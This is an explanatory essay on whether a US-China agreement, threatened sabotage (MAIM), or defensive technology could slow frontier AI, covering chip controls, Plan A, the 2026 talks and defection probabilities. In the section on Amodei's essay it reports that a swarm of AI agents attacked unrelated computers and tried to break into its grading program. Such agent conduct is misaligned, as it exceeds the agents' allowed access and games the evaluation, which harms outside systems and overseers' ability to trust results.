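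The 1972 freeze limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides put several warheads on each missile, and the number of warheads kept rising. The treaties are still good evidence that two hostile powers can limit an arms race without the rest of the world. They are weaker evidence for a pause in AI development, because a small secret project might defeat a pause, whereas a dozen hidden missiles would have made little difference when each superpower already had thousands of weapons.

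### Chips and the machines that make them

Even if both leading powers kept a pause, a third state might carry on. Supporters of a small agreement reply that the third state would need chips, and that few companies can make them. Governments have long controlled nuclear exports for a similar reason. The supply chain for AI chips runs through these firms, among others:

| Stage | Leading firms | Location |
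|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| | Huawei | China |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan |
| | Samsung | South Korea |
| | Intel | United States |
| | SMIC | China |
| Fast memory, which sits beside the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung | South Korea |
| | Micron | United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | ASML | Netherlands |
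| Other chip-making machines | Applied Materials and Lam Research | United States |
| | Tokyo Electron | Japan |

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) argues that this concentration, together with the size and visibility of the data centres, would let international rules focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He assumes that AI will continue to improve mainly through greater computing power. The institutions he proposes include a "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation treaty for advanced chips. Its first phase would give each chip a unique identity number and enter it in a registry.

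Together, the suppliers could deny a third state large orders of new chips, the machines to make its own, and the spare parts and servicing those machines need. That state would then have to build several difficult industries at once. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Taiwan does most of the fabrication and packaging of AI chips, and even the United States would need years to bring the supply chains for its AI data centres home.

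The suppliers could not take back chips they had already delivered, or easily stop smugglers. They would also have to monitor companies that rent out computing power, because a customer can use a chip over the internet without owning it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the American government tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. Hardware controls also would not remove published research methods or AI models that people have already downloaded.

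The United States and China could not operate these controls by themselves. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of the plan described below, says that all the relevant chip designers and factories are in the two countries or in "client states kept on very short leashes". This is probably too confident. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each supply something that neither power can quickly replace, and Taiwan's status is one of the main disputes between the two. An effective group would probably need about six members, still far fewer than the 193 member states of the United Nations.

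Its two largest members would also have to stop using the supply chain against each other. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that the best chip China may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip. According to AsiaOne, he added that China has ordered few of them while it tries to build its own supply, and that China is probably many years behind. If China succeeds, it could sell chips to states that the United States wants to exclude. Controlling the supply would then require China's cooperation, but China would have less reason to join because it would need American chips less.

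### Plan A

The most detailed plan for a two-power agreement comes from the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which competition to build AI ends badly. The sequel, *AI 2040* by Larsen and colleagues, was published in July 2026. It describes, year by year, how the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

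The two countries make their deal in 2029. Each declares its chips and data centres, and new training pauses everywhere while they negotiate detailed rules. Training then resumes under what the plan calls total research transparency, according to *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1's unofficial digest, which quotes the scenario at length. Leading companies must publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. They should not publish the models' weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone run a copy, because a secret project could use them.

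Both countries then raise the permitted level of AI at the same rate. In 2035, when the systems match the best human experts, the countries pause again. During this second pause, which lasts until 2040, researchers use the existing systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. According to Gan, how long such a pause could survive a secret advance depends on how fast each side can detect and respond to one.

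Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Alexander reports an estimate that they could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because large data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers keep sales records. A country with the equivalent of two million H100s could still hide 30,000 of them. At the speed assumed earlier for a smaller group of H100s, these could reach the upper training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in under a day. Plan A's designers accept this risk because they calculate that a hidden project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan can therefore tolerate imperfect inspections only if that calculation is roughly right.

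In Larsen and colleagues' scenario, China consents because the United States is well ahead in both AI and chips in 2029, and China would prefer an enforced tie to a probable defeat. They seriously consider a complete and lasting halt as an alternative, which they call Plan S, but think it would plausibly collapse within about a decade and start another race. They point to the strategic arms treaties, which lapsed after about thirty years. Scher and colleagues want a halt that can last for decades, whereas Plan A is meant to finish the work before the agreement fails.

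In case the agreement fails early, each power would build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, the United States and Canada would move to take over the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its own chips to keep them out of American hands. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia, so neither power would have the new chips for a renewed race. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* records a doubt that Canadian voters would allow this, especially if Canada were chosen for its weakness. Mowshowitz does not think this part of the plan is especially hard, provided the economics work.

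Plan A gives little reason to expect the two governments to agree. Alexander acknowledges that the story assumes a wise America, while other countries behave as they naturally would. The plan's designers expect the leading American AI companies to oppose the deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan gives both countries the best features of both systems. Under the plan, the American government gains a Chinese degree of command over industry, and China becomes as open to auditors as the United States.

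*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no procedure, once both sides have signed, for settling disagreements before one side destroys the other's most valuable investments. This is a serious gap, but it isn't inherent to two-party agreements. The American and Soviet governments had a joint commission for this purpose from the beginning.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

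So far the United States and China have agreed to talk. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that a Chinese spokesman confirmed the decision. When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The White House did not say what would count as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

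China's account includes the same dialogue, date and channel, but differs on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and kept using the term "artificial intelligence".

The two governments differ more seriously over whether their talks should lead to wider rules involving other countries. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the ministry, called the dialogue an important pathway for AI that benefits everyone, and said that China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing the technology (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward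 global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also quotes him as rejecting any "globalist scheme of control".

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that his aims included sharing methods for testing advanced models and establishing the incident channel. The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

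The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes beyond the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But reports of the Shenzhen meeting up to 21 November describe no separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held the promised exchange or the leaders' own conversation replaced it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

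Neither government has agreed to restrain AI development by limiting training, chips or research, and Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead.

The incident channel still needs work. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the September results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

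States can open a communication channel before they agree on a treaty. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline nine years before the 1972 arms control agreements, but the Soviet Union built more than a thousand long-range missiles in those nine years.

### States without a vote

A state that took no part in the bargain may well ask why two rivals should decide how fast everyone's technology advances. In Plan A, other countries eventually join, though Alexander calls them observers without much of a vote. In return for following the rules, they receive data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, describes a somewhat broader arrangement. The agreement would come to include every country with a major AI programme or part of the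 chip supply chain. Each would regulate its own companies, and all could check on one another.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that democracies other than the United States would get any real say, because China would object if they could outvote it. The United States would hardly let a majority friendly to China decide either, so both powers have a reason to give each other's allies few votes.

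A few capable states have written rules for others before. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of what became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments then won additions, including a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament, and most of them eventually joined. India refused, calling the treaty discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Many states without India's scientists and reactors also resented the treaty but could do little to undermine it.

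A two-power agreement can therefore survive much resentment, provided the resentment does not come from capable states or important suppliers. Those governments would probably need a real vote as well as a share of the benefits. Critics who think it unjust for a few states to govern a technology that affects everyone can fairly reply that countries without a vote would still live with the consequences if the two powers chose badly.

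### The next developer

If only the United States and China halted, a group of smaller powers might be the next to catch up. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies, many of them European, could probably produce leading models within a few years by pooling the computing power they already have, plan to build or could readily obtain. It cautions mainly that they would need much more investment to keep up as the leading models improved. A pause would remove that difficulty by halting those improvements.

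Defenders of a small agreement can answer that part of this computing power does not exist yet. If the suppliers withheld new chips, the pooled effort would have only the chips its members already had. Plan A would also give such countries access to AI systems that they would otherwise spend heavily to match. But a European group might include the Netherlands, the home of ASML, and so have some power to withhold supplies itself. Bringing these countries into the agreement early would be safer than relying on cutting them off.

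Controlling chips also becomes less useful if people learn to do more with fewer of them. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to discover and publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replies that about 90 per cent of progress in methods depends on large amounts of computing power, so restricting chips would slow the research too. Neither offers enough evidence to settle this. Alexander accepts that once ordinary university equipment can train a dangerous system, states that distrust each other could not rely on any agreement, because anyone could hide the few machines needed. Scher and colleagues think their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it.

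The objection that a small agreement only delays the next developer is therefore largely correct, but the delay could still be valuable. The two powers could use it to make AI safer, build defences and admit other capable states before those states could go ahead alone. If they admitted nobody, the number of capable states outside the agreement might grow over a ten-year pause.

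## The case for acting without an agreement

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. Some writers therefore ask what a state can do for its own safety without waiting for others. It could try to stay ahead of its rivals, so that a careful developer reaches each dangerous stage first. It could threaten to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominance. Or it could build defences, so that another state's recklessness does less harm.

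### Keeping the lead

The usual argument against one state holding back alone is that somebody less careful will then develop the technology. In May 2025 a New York Times interviewer asked J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be at the mercy of Chinese AI. In Paris three months earlier he had said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title.

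Officials used stronger language in 2026. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Scott Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

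These statements assume that a lead in AI quickly becomes a lead in national power. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, explained why it might in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. He imagined a data centre that does the work of a new country of ten million people, each as able as a Nobel Prize winner in any field. It would speed up the economy and scientific research, and could probably analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones.

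A lead also gives a country time to be careful. If the United States is a year ahead of China, it can spend six months testing a new model and still be ahead. If the two are level, any delay puts it behind. Scott Alexander argued in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025) that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China. He thought this was worth a lead of one to two years, and that safety rules would use up too little of it to matter. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote a year later that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

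Even a country with a comfortable lead may find it hard to slow down, because its companies also compete with one another. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had just postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of the national lead he describes, but could be half or more of one company's lead over another. The government can help without a foreign agreement by making all its own companies wait.

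### Where Amodei supports the lead and where he asks for coordination

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) defends the American lead but also calls for slowing down. Two developments had convinced him that safety work was falling behind. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. And that summer, a swarm of AI agents from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought that an extra year or two of safety research, before models reached critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the danger.

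His proposals ask different things of different groups:

| Who would act | What Amodei proposes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, alone if necessary | Give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees |
| AI companies in democracies | Agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support |
| Democratic and authoritarian governments | Coordinate as far as they can verify compliance |
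| The United States and its allies, against China | Withhold advanced chips and chip-making equipment, stop smuggling, and prevent companies from copying American models |

Only the first and last of these proposals need no agreement between rivals. The copying that worries him is mostly unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". But he also wrote that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". According to The New Indian Express, he set out four levels of such cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The level below the full pause is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he modelled on the US-Soviet missile agreements.

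In a second part, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei responds to the worry about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

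This is plausible for one delay, but delays add up. If a company produced two major models a year and lost the whole waiting period each time, its lead would shrink by four to six months a year. A six-month lead would then last only 12 to 18 months unless its rivals slowed down too. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older models while they waited.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. If so, Amodei objects only to pausing alone, and a good enough agreement would remove his objection. If not, he has reasons to continue that are unrelated to China. Amodei gives two such reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, but he does not say whether they would be enough by themselves to justify continuing.

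### Slowing down while pulling ahead

The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. This is arithmetically possible, because if chip controls delay China by six months, the United States can spend six months on safety and stay as far ahead as before. But China also has to be willing to cooperate later, and the controls make it less willing. A spokesman for its foreign ministry responded to the September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". KPBS reports that the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook.

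Peter Salib, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), would use the same pressure for a different purpose. He argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development and then drop that threat in exchange for a deal that slows both countries. The United States would be bargaining with its lead, and would have to be willing to give some of it up. This seems a better answer to the objection than Amodei's, though it means the lead is no longer an alternative to an agreement.

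China can also apply pressure. It supplies many components of American data centres, as well as rare earths, metals used in precision-guided missiles and drones. NDTV reports that the Trump administration has kept its controls on the most advanced chips, but has held back from harsher measures against smuggling in Southeast Asia and from sanctions on Chinese companies found to have copied American models. Although the administration talks of winning at all costs, it has had to consider what China could withhold. American controls on chip-making equipment also depend on Dutch and Japanese cooperation, so even this supposedly independent policy needs a small coalition.

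### What the lead is for

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026) he complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

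Supporters of the lead can answer that even a small chance of permanent domination by a rival may justify a good deal of expense. But the same reasoning applies to a small chance that the leader loses control of its own AI, and that chance grows as the leader moves faster.

If the leader builds a safe system that can protect everyone from dangerous ones built later, the leader's work is a single best effort, like deflecting an asteroid, and the other states need not have agreed to anything. Yudkowsky (2008) hoped for something close to this from the first developer. If the system cannot provide that protection, the world is back with Yudkowsky's deck of cards, and a later developer can still cause the catastrophe. The leader will have gained useful time, but the other capable states will eventually have to restrain themselves.

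A leader powerful enough to protect everyone could probably also dominate everyone. Its rivals could see this coming and might act before it gained that power.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build their case on this reaction in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of the AI data company Scale AI. They criticise the proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a US congressional commission had recommended. They argue that satellites could easily detect such a project and that China would respond before it was finished.

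Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens a state whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI. A rival that keeps control may be able to dictate to everyone else, and one that loses control puts everyone in danger. A state that expects either outcome has a strong reason to disable the project first. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. They present it more as a description of the great powers' current position than as a policy for governments to adopt.

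They also doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work. Armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a halt, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Threats of sabotage do not require trust, because each state can act on what its own spies discover.

The saboteurs could escalate in stages. Spies could steal details of the project, and insiders or hackers could then quietly spoil its training data or make its chips fail more often. This damage is hard to distinguish from ordinary faults, since large training runs often go wrong anyway. The next stages are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary.

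An invented example shows how such threats could work where an agreement might fail. Suppose a state gains 10 if its bid for dominance succeeds and loses 4 if it fails. If one rival has an even chance of stopping the project, the attempt is worth 3 on average (half of 10 minus half of 4), so the state goes ahead. If a second, equally capable rival acts independently, the chance of success falls to one in four and the average value to −0.5, so the state doesn't try. Each additional capable state is another possible defector from an agreement, but under deterrence it is also another possible saboteur of any bid for dominance.

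However, extra saboteurs can make mistakes. If each rival independently has a 10 per cent chance in a given year of mistaking an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one such mistake that year is 19 per cent with two rivals and 41 per cent with five.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation against a state that uses its weapons, but sabotage has to happen while the rival is still building. This difference affects every condition the threat depends on.

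A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but a state has to discover an AI project before it is complete. Satellite pictures show large data centres but not what happens inside them. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to find out what is happening inside, because at most companies a single unknown flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software would let them in. They also suggest inspections by AI systems that would report whether a site was keeping the rules without revealing its secrets, though inspections, unlike espionage, require consent.

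**Vulnerable facilities.** During the Cold War each superpower's cities were open to attack, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 helped keep them that way. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that data centres are at least as exposed. Nobody can defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building it deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. They still want states to agree formally not to fortify their data centres, because even a rumour of fortification could provoke an attack. Their strategy, which is supposed to work without long negotiations, would then depend partly on a treaty.

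A threat of sabotage is less credible than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because a state that has just suffered a nuclear attack has little left to lose, while a state considering sabotage is still at peace and may be about to start a war with a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Nor did the United States attack the Soviet programme while it had a nuclear monopoly. Nuclear deterrence has a good record of preventing great powers from using the bomb against each other, but it did not prevent them from acquiring it, and MAIM would have to prevent acquisition.

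Cyberattacks are cheaper than bombing and easier to deny, so a government might use them where it would not risk starting a war by bombing. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, did not lead to war. But Iran soon replaced the machines and enriched more uranium than before.

**Known red lines.** It is much harder to tell when an AI project has become intolerable than whether someone has exploded a nuclear weapon over a city. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better ones. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if these sped up research only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. But companies are approaching this gradually. Anthropic already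 uses its models to help build their successors, and there is no clear point at which this becomes full automation. A rival could therefore strike too early, or wait for a clearer sign until it was too late.

### Criticism of sabotage as a strategy

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical paper on the risks of competition in AI, describes deterrence as promising in some respects. Mutual deterrence leads both sides to slow down, whereas in a race each speeds up because the other does. The paper treats deterrence as especially important if there is good evidence that an AI catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is close.

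It also raises serious doubts about deterrence, which could slow AI progress for a while but is unlikely to stop it permanently, and whose threats could lead to military escalation. The situation would be most unstable if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, because only the threat of missile attack would remain. Governments would then have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and risking war.

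Hendrycks and colleagues accept that escalation is a danger. They want states to make the steps of escalation clear to one another, improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need to use missiles, and build data centres far from cities. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, because states that want the benefits of more capable AI would have a reason to open their projects to inspection and so avoid sabotage. Verification would gradually replace deterrence.

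These replies address the length of the standoff better than they address resistant projects. Companies have good reasons to protect their systems from spies and thieves, and Anthropic cited better security for its next model as one reason for the delay in training. If that work succeeds, it will also block the quieter forms of sabotage, because a state cannot easily keep thieves out of its most valuable AI projects and still leave them open to a rival's hackers.

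Deterrence also cannot deal with everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues do not think that threats would reliably deter terrorists or small "pariah" states, so they want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium and track where each one goes. Tracking them would require help from every important supplier and transit country. Deterrence therefore reduces the number of states that must promise restraint in developing AI, perhaps to none, but it still requires a good deal of cooperation over red lines, inspections and chips.

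### Building defences first

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. For example, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective equipment, and as little as possible on biological weapons. One country can't slow down dangerous technologies alone, but it can speed up protective ones without an agreement. A vaccine works even if no one has promised not to release a virus.

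Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, emphasises the protective half. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called his approach d/acc, usually short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for "decentralised" or "differential". He favours technologies that make it easier to protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as better air filters, early detection of outbreaks and software with mathematically provable security. Laboratories, companies and volunteers can work on these without a treaty. Buterin also offers this approach as an alternative to a world government, and he thinks societies that are easy to defend tend to be freer.

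AI companies have taken up part of this programme. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. The framework would require the largest developers to submit to outside testing. In addition to this regulation, it would have society invest in defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks.

### Whether defence can keep up

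Yudkowsky warned that defence usually takes more sophistication than attack. He noted that armies used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine, and that no shield can stop a nuclear explosion, so states rely on fear of retaliation for protection.

Some biological evidence supports his view. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive for mice, accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. Hendrycks and colleagues add that many viruses still have no cure, and that an engineered pathogen could spread widely before anyone developed a treatment.

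Hendrycks and colleagues are also pessimistic about power grids and water systems. Operators may leave known software flaws unrepaired for years or decades, because they cannot interrupt the service or because the company that wrote the program no longer exists. Even a defender who repairs 95 flaws out of 100 leaves five, and an attacker needs only one. Hendrycks and colleagues make an exception for frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser. This suggests that grids and water systems are vulnerable partly because of a lack of money and maintenance, which a determined government could address.

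Defence against disease does not have to be so complete. If each infected person passes a virus to three others, an outbreak grows. Measures that prevent 70 per cent of these infections bring the number down to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out even though none of the measures is perfect. Several of them, including masks and ventilation, are much simpler than designing a virus. A pathogen that each infected person passes to ten others would be harder to stop, because measures would have to prevent more than 90 per cent of infections.

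Yudkowsky's rule therefore holds better for some dangers than for others, depending on whether the defence arrives in time. The smallpox vaccine came very late, but it eventually ended the disease. A late defence can still save most people if the attack is slower or weaker. If the first attack could destroy civilisation, the defence has to be ready before anyone can launch it.

### What one state's defences can do

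Defences also differ in how much they depend on other states:

| Defence | What one state gains by acting alone |
|---|---|
| Stocks of vaccines and protective masks | Protection for its own people |
| Filters and ultraviolet lamps that clean indoor air | Fewer infections in its own buildings, even from unknown germs |
| Repairs to widely used software | Protection for its own systems, and for anyone abroad who installs the repairs |
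| Testing of sewage and travellers for new diseases | Early warning of outbreaks at home, but less warning of those abroad |
| Checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Little, if buyers can order from a country that makes no checks |

Masks, clean air and secure software remove the need for wide participation when they are good enough. A state that has them is safer whatever its neighbours do, and its neighbours lose nothing by copying them. Disease monitoring, however, works better the more countries take part. Checks on DNA orders are more a restriction on attackers than a defence, and an attacker can avoid them by ordering from a country that doesn't take part.

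Defences that work against small groups may not be enough against states. Bostrom expected that even with a good defence against a limited attack with self-replicating machines, there would still be a danger of an arms race between states that had the technology. Two roughly equal rivals would be tempted to build up their weapons and to strike first. Some defences would make this worse. A reliable missile shield, for example, would protect its owner from retaliation, so a rival might attack before the shield was finished.

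The hardest case is superintelligence, because nobody knows what a defence against it would look like. Secure software and clean air would close off some ways for a hostile system to do harm, but a system much more capable than its opponents might find others. Buterin is not willing to rely on defence alone, and in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he suggested that if milder rules such as legal liability proved inadequate, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI systems would run only on chips that three international bodies reapproved every week. These controls would have to cover nearly all the world's advanced chips.

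## How many states could cause the harm alone

Where no reliable defence exists, the danger depends on how many states could build the technology and how likely each is to do so. Supporters of a small agreement think few states could build it, while supporters of a universal ban think many already can or soon will. A short formula shows how much the danger differs between these two views.

### The chance that at least one state defects

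Suppose that *n* states could each cause a catastrophe alone, that each has the same probability *p* of defecting in a given year, and that they decide independently. Each state holds back with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one defects with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over ten years each state has ten opportunities to defect, so the exponent becomes 10*n*.

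If *p* is 1 per cent a year, the chance of a defection grows quickly with the number of states. The last column shows how low *p* would have to be to keep the ten-year risk at 10 per cent.

| Capable states | Chance of a defection within a year | Within ten years | Yearly *p* for a ten-year risk of 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 per cent | 18 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 9 | 8.6 per cent | 60 per cent | 0.12 per cent |
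| 190 | 85 per cent | Almost 100 per cent | 0.006 per cent |

Nine of the world's roughly 190 states now have nuclear weapons. If only two states could cause the harm alone, the world would more likely than not get through 30 years without a defection, but if all 190 could, there would probably be one within the first year.

Nobody can measure *p*, each capable state's chance of defecting, and the 1 per cent is only an illustration. But while the total risk is small, it is roughly *p* times *n*, the number of capable states, so halving either reduces the risk by about the same amount. Export controls mainly reduce *n*, while treaties, inspections and security guarantees mainly reduce *p*.

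### Unequal states and linked decisions

Real states differ a good deal in how likely they are to defect. Suppose eight of nine capable states each have a 0.1 per cent chance of defecting in a year, and the ninth has a 5 per cent chance. Multiplying the states' chances of not defecting gives a 94.2 per cent chance that none defects, so the total risk is 5.8 per cent, nearly all of it from the ninth. If diplomats made that state as unlikely to defect as the others, the total risk would fall to 0.9 per cent. A state that cannot build the technology has a *p* of zero until it acquires the means.

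States also react to the same events. Suppose a crisis comes one year in ten, each of the nine states then has a 10 per cent chance of defecting, and none defects in other years. Each state's average chance of defecting is still 1 per cent a year. The chance of at least one defection in a given year falls from 8.6 to 6.1 per cent, because defections happen only in crisis years, but the chance of two or more in the same year rises from 0.3 to 2.3 per cent. One defection can provoke the next, as when a state arms because its neighbour has. The formula gives the chance of the first defection but not the number that follow.

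The importance of later defections depends on how much damage each can do. If the first is fatal, later ones make no difference. If the world can survive one defector but not two, the ten-year risk from nine independent states falls from 60 to 21 per cent. If it can survive two but not three, the risk is about 5 per cent. The world has already survived several new nuclear powers, so the nuclear record is better evidence of how many states defect than of what happens when a single defection is catastrophic.

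### The nuclear forecasts of the 1960s

President Kennedy said on 21 March 1963 that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975, unless the talks on a nuclear test ban succeeded (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25.

About seven states had nuclear weapons by 1975, counting Israel, which has never admitted having them, and India, which had tested a device the year before. Nine states have them now, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearbook. They are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

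Kennedy had based his warning on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, reprints McNamara's estimates of how soon each country could test a bomb and how much it wanted one. Some of them appear here beside what happened:

| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
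| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Never built a bomb |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Probably had a bomb by the late 1960s |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Did secret research, then gave up |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built a bomb |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built a bomb |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | Gave up after losing a war in 1967 |

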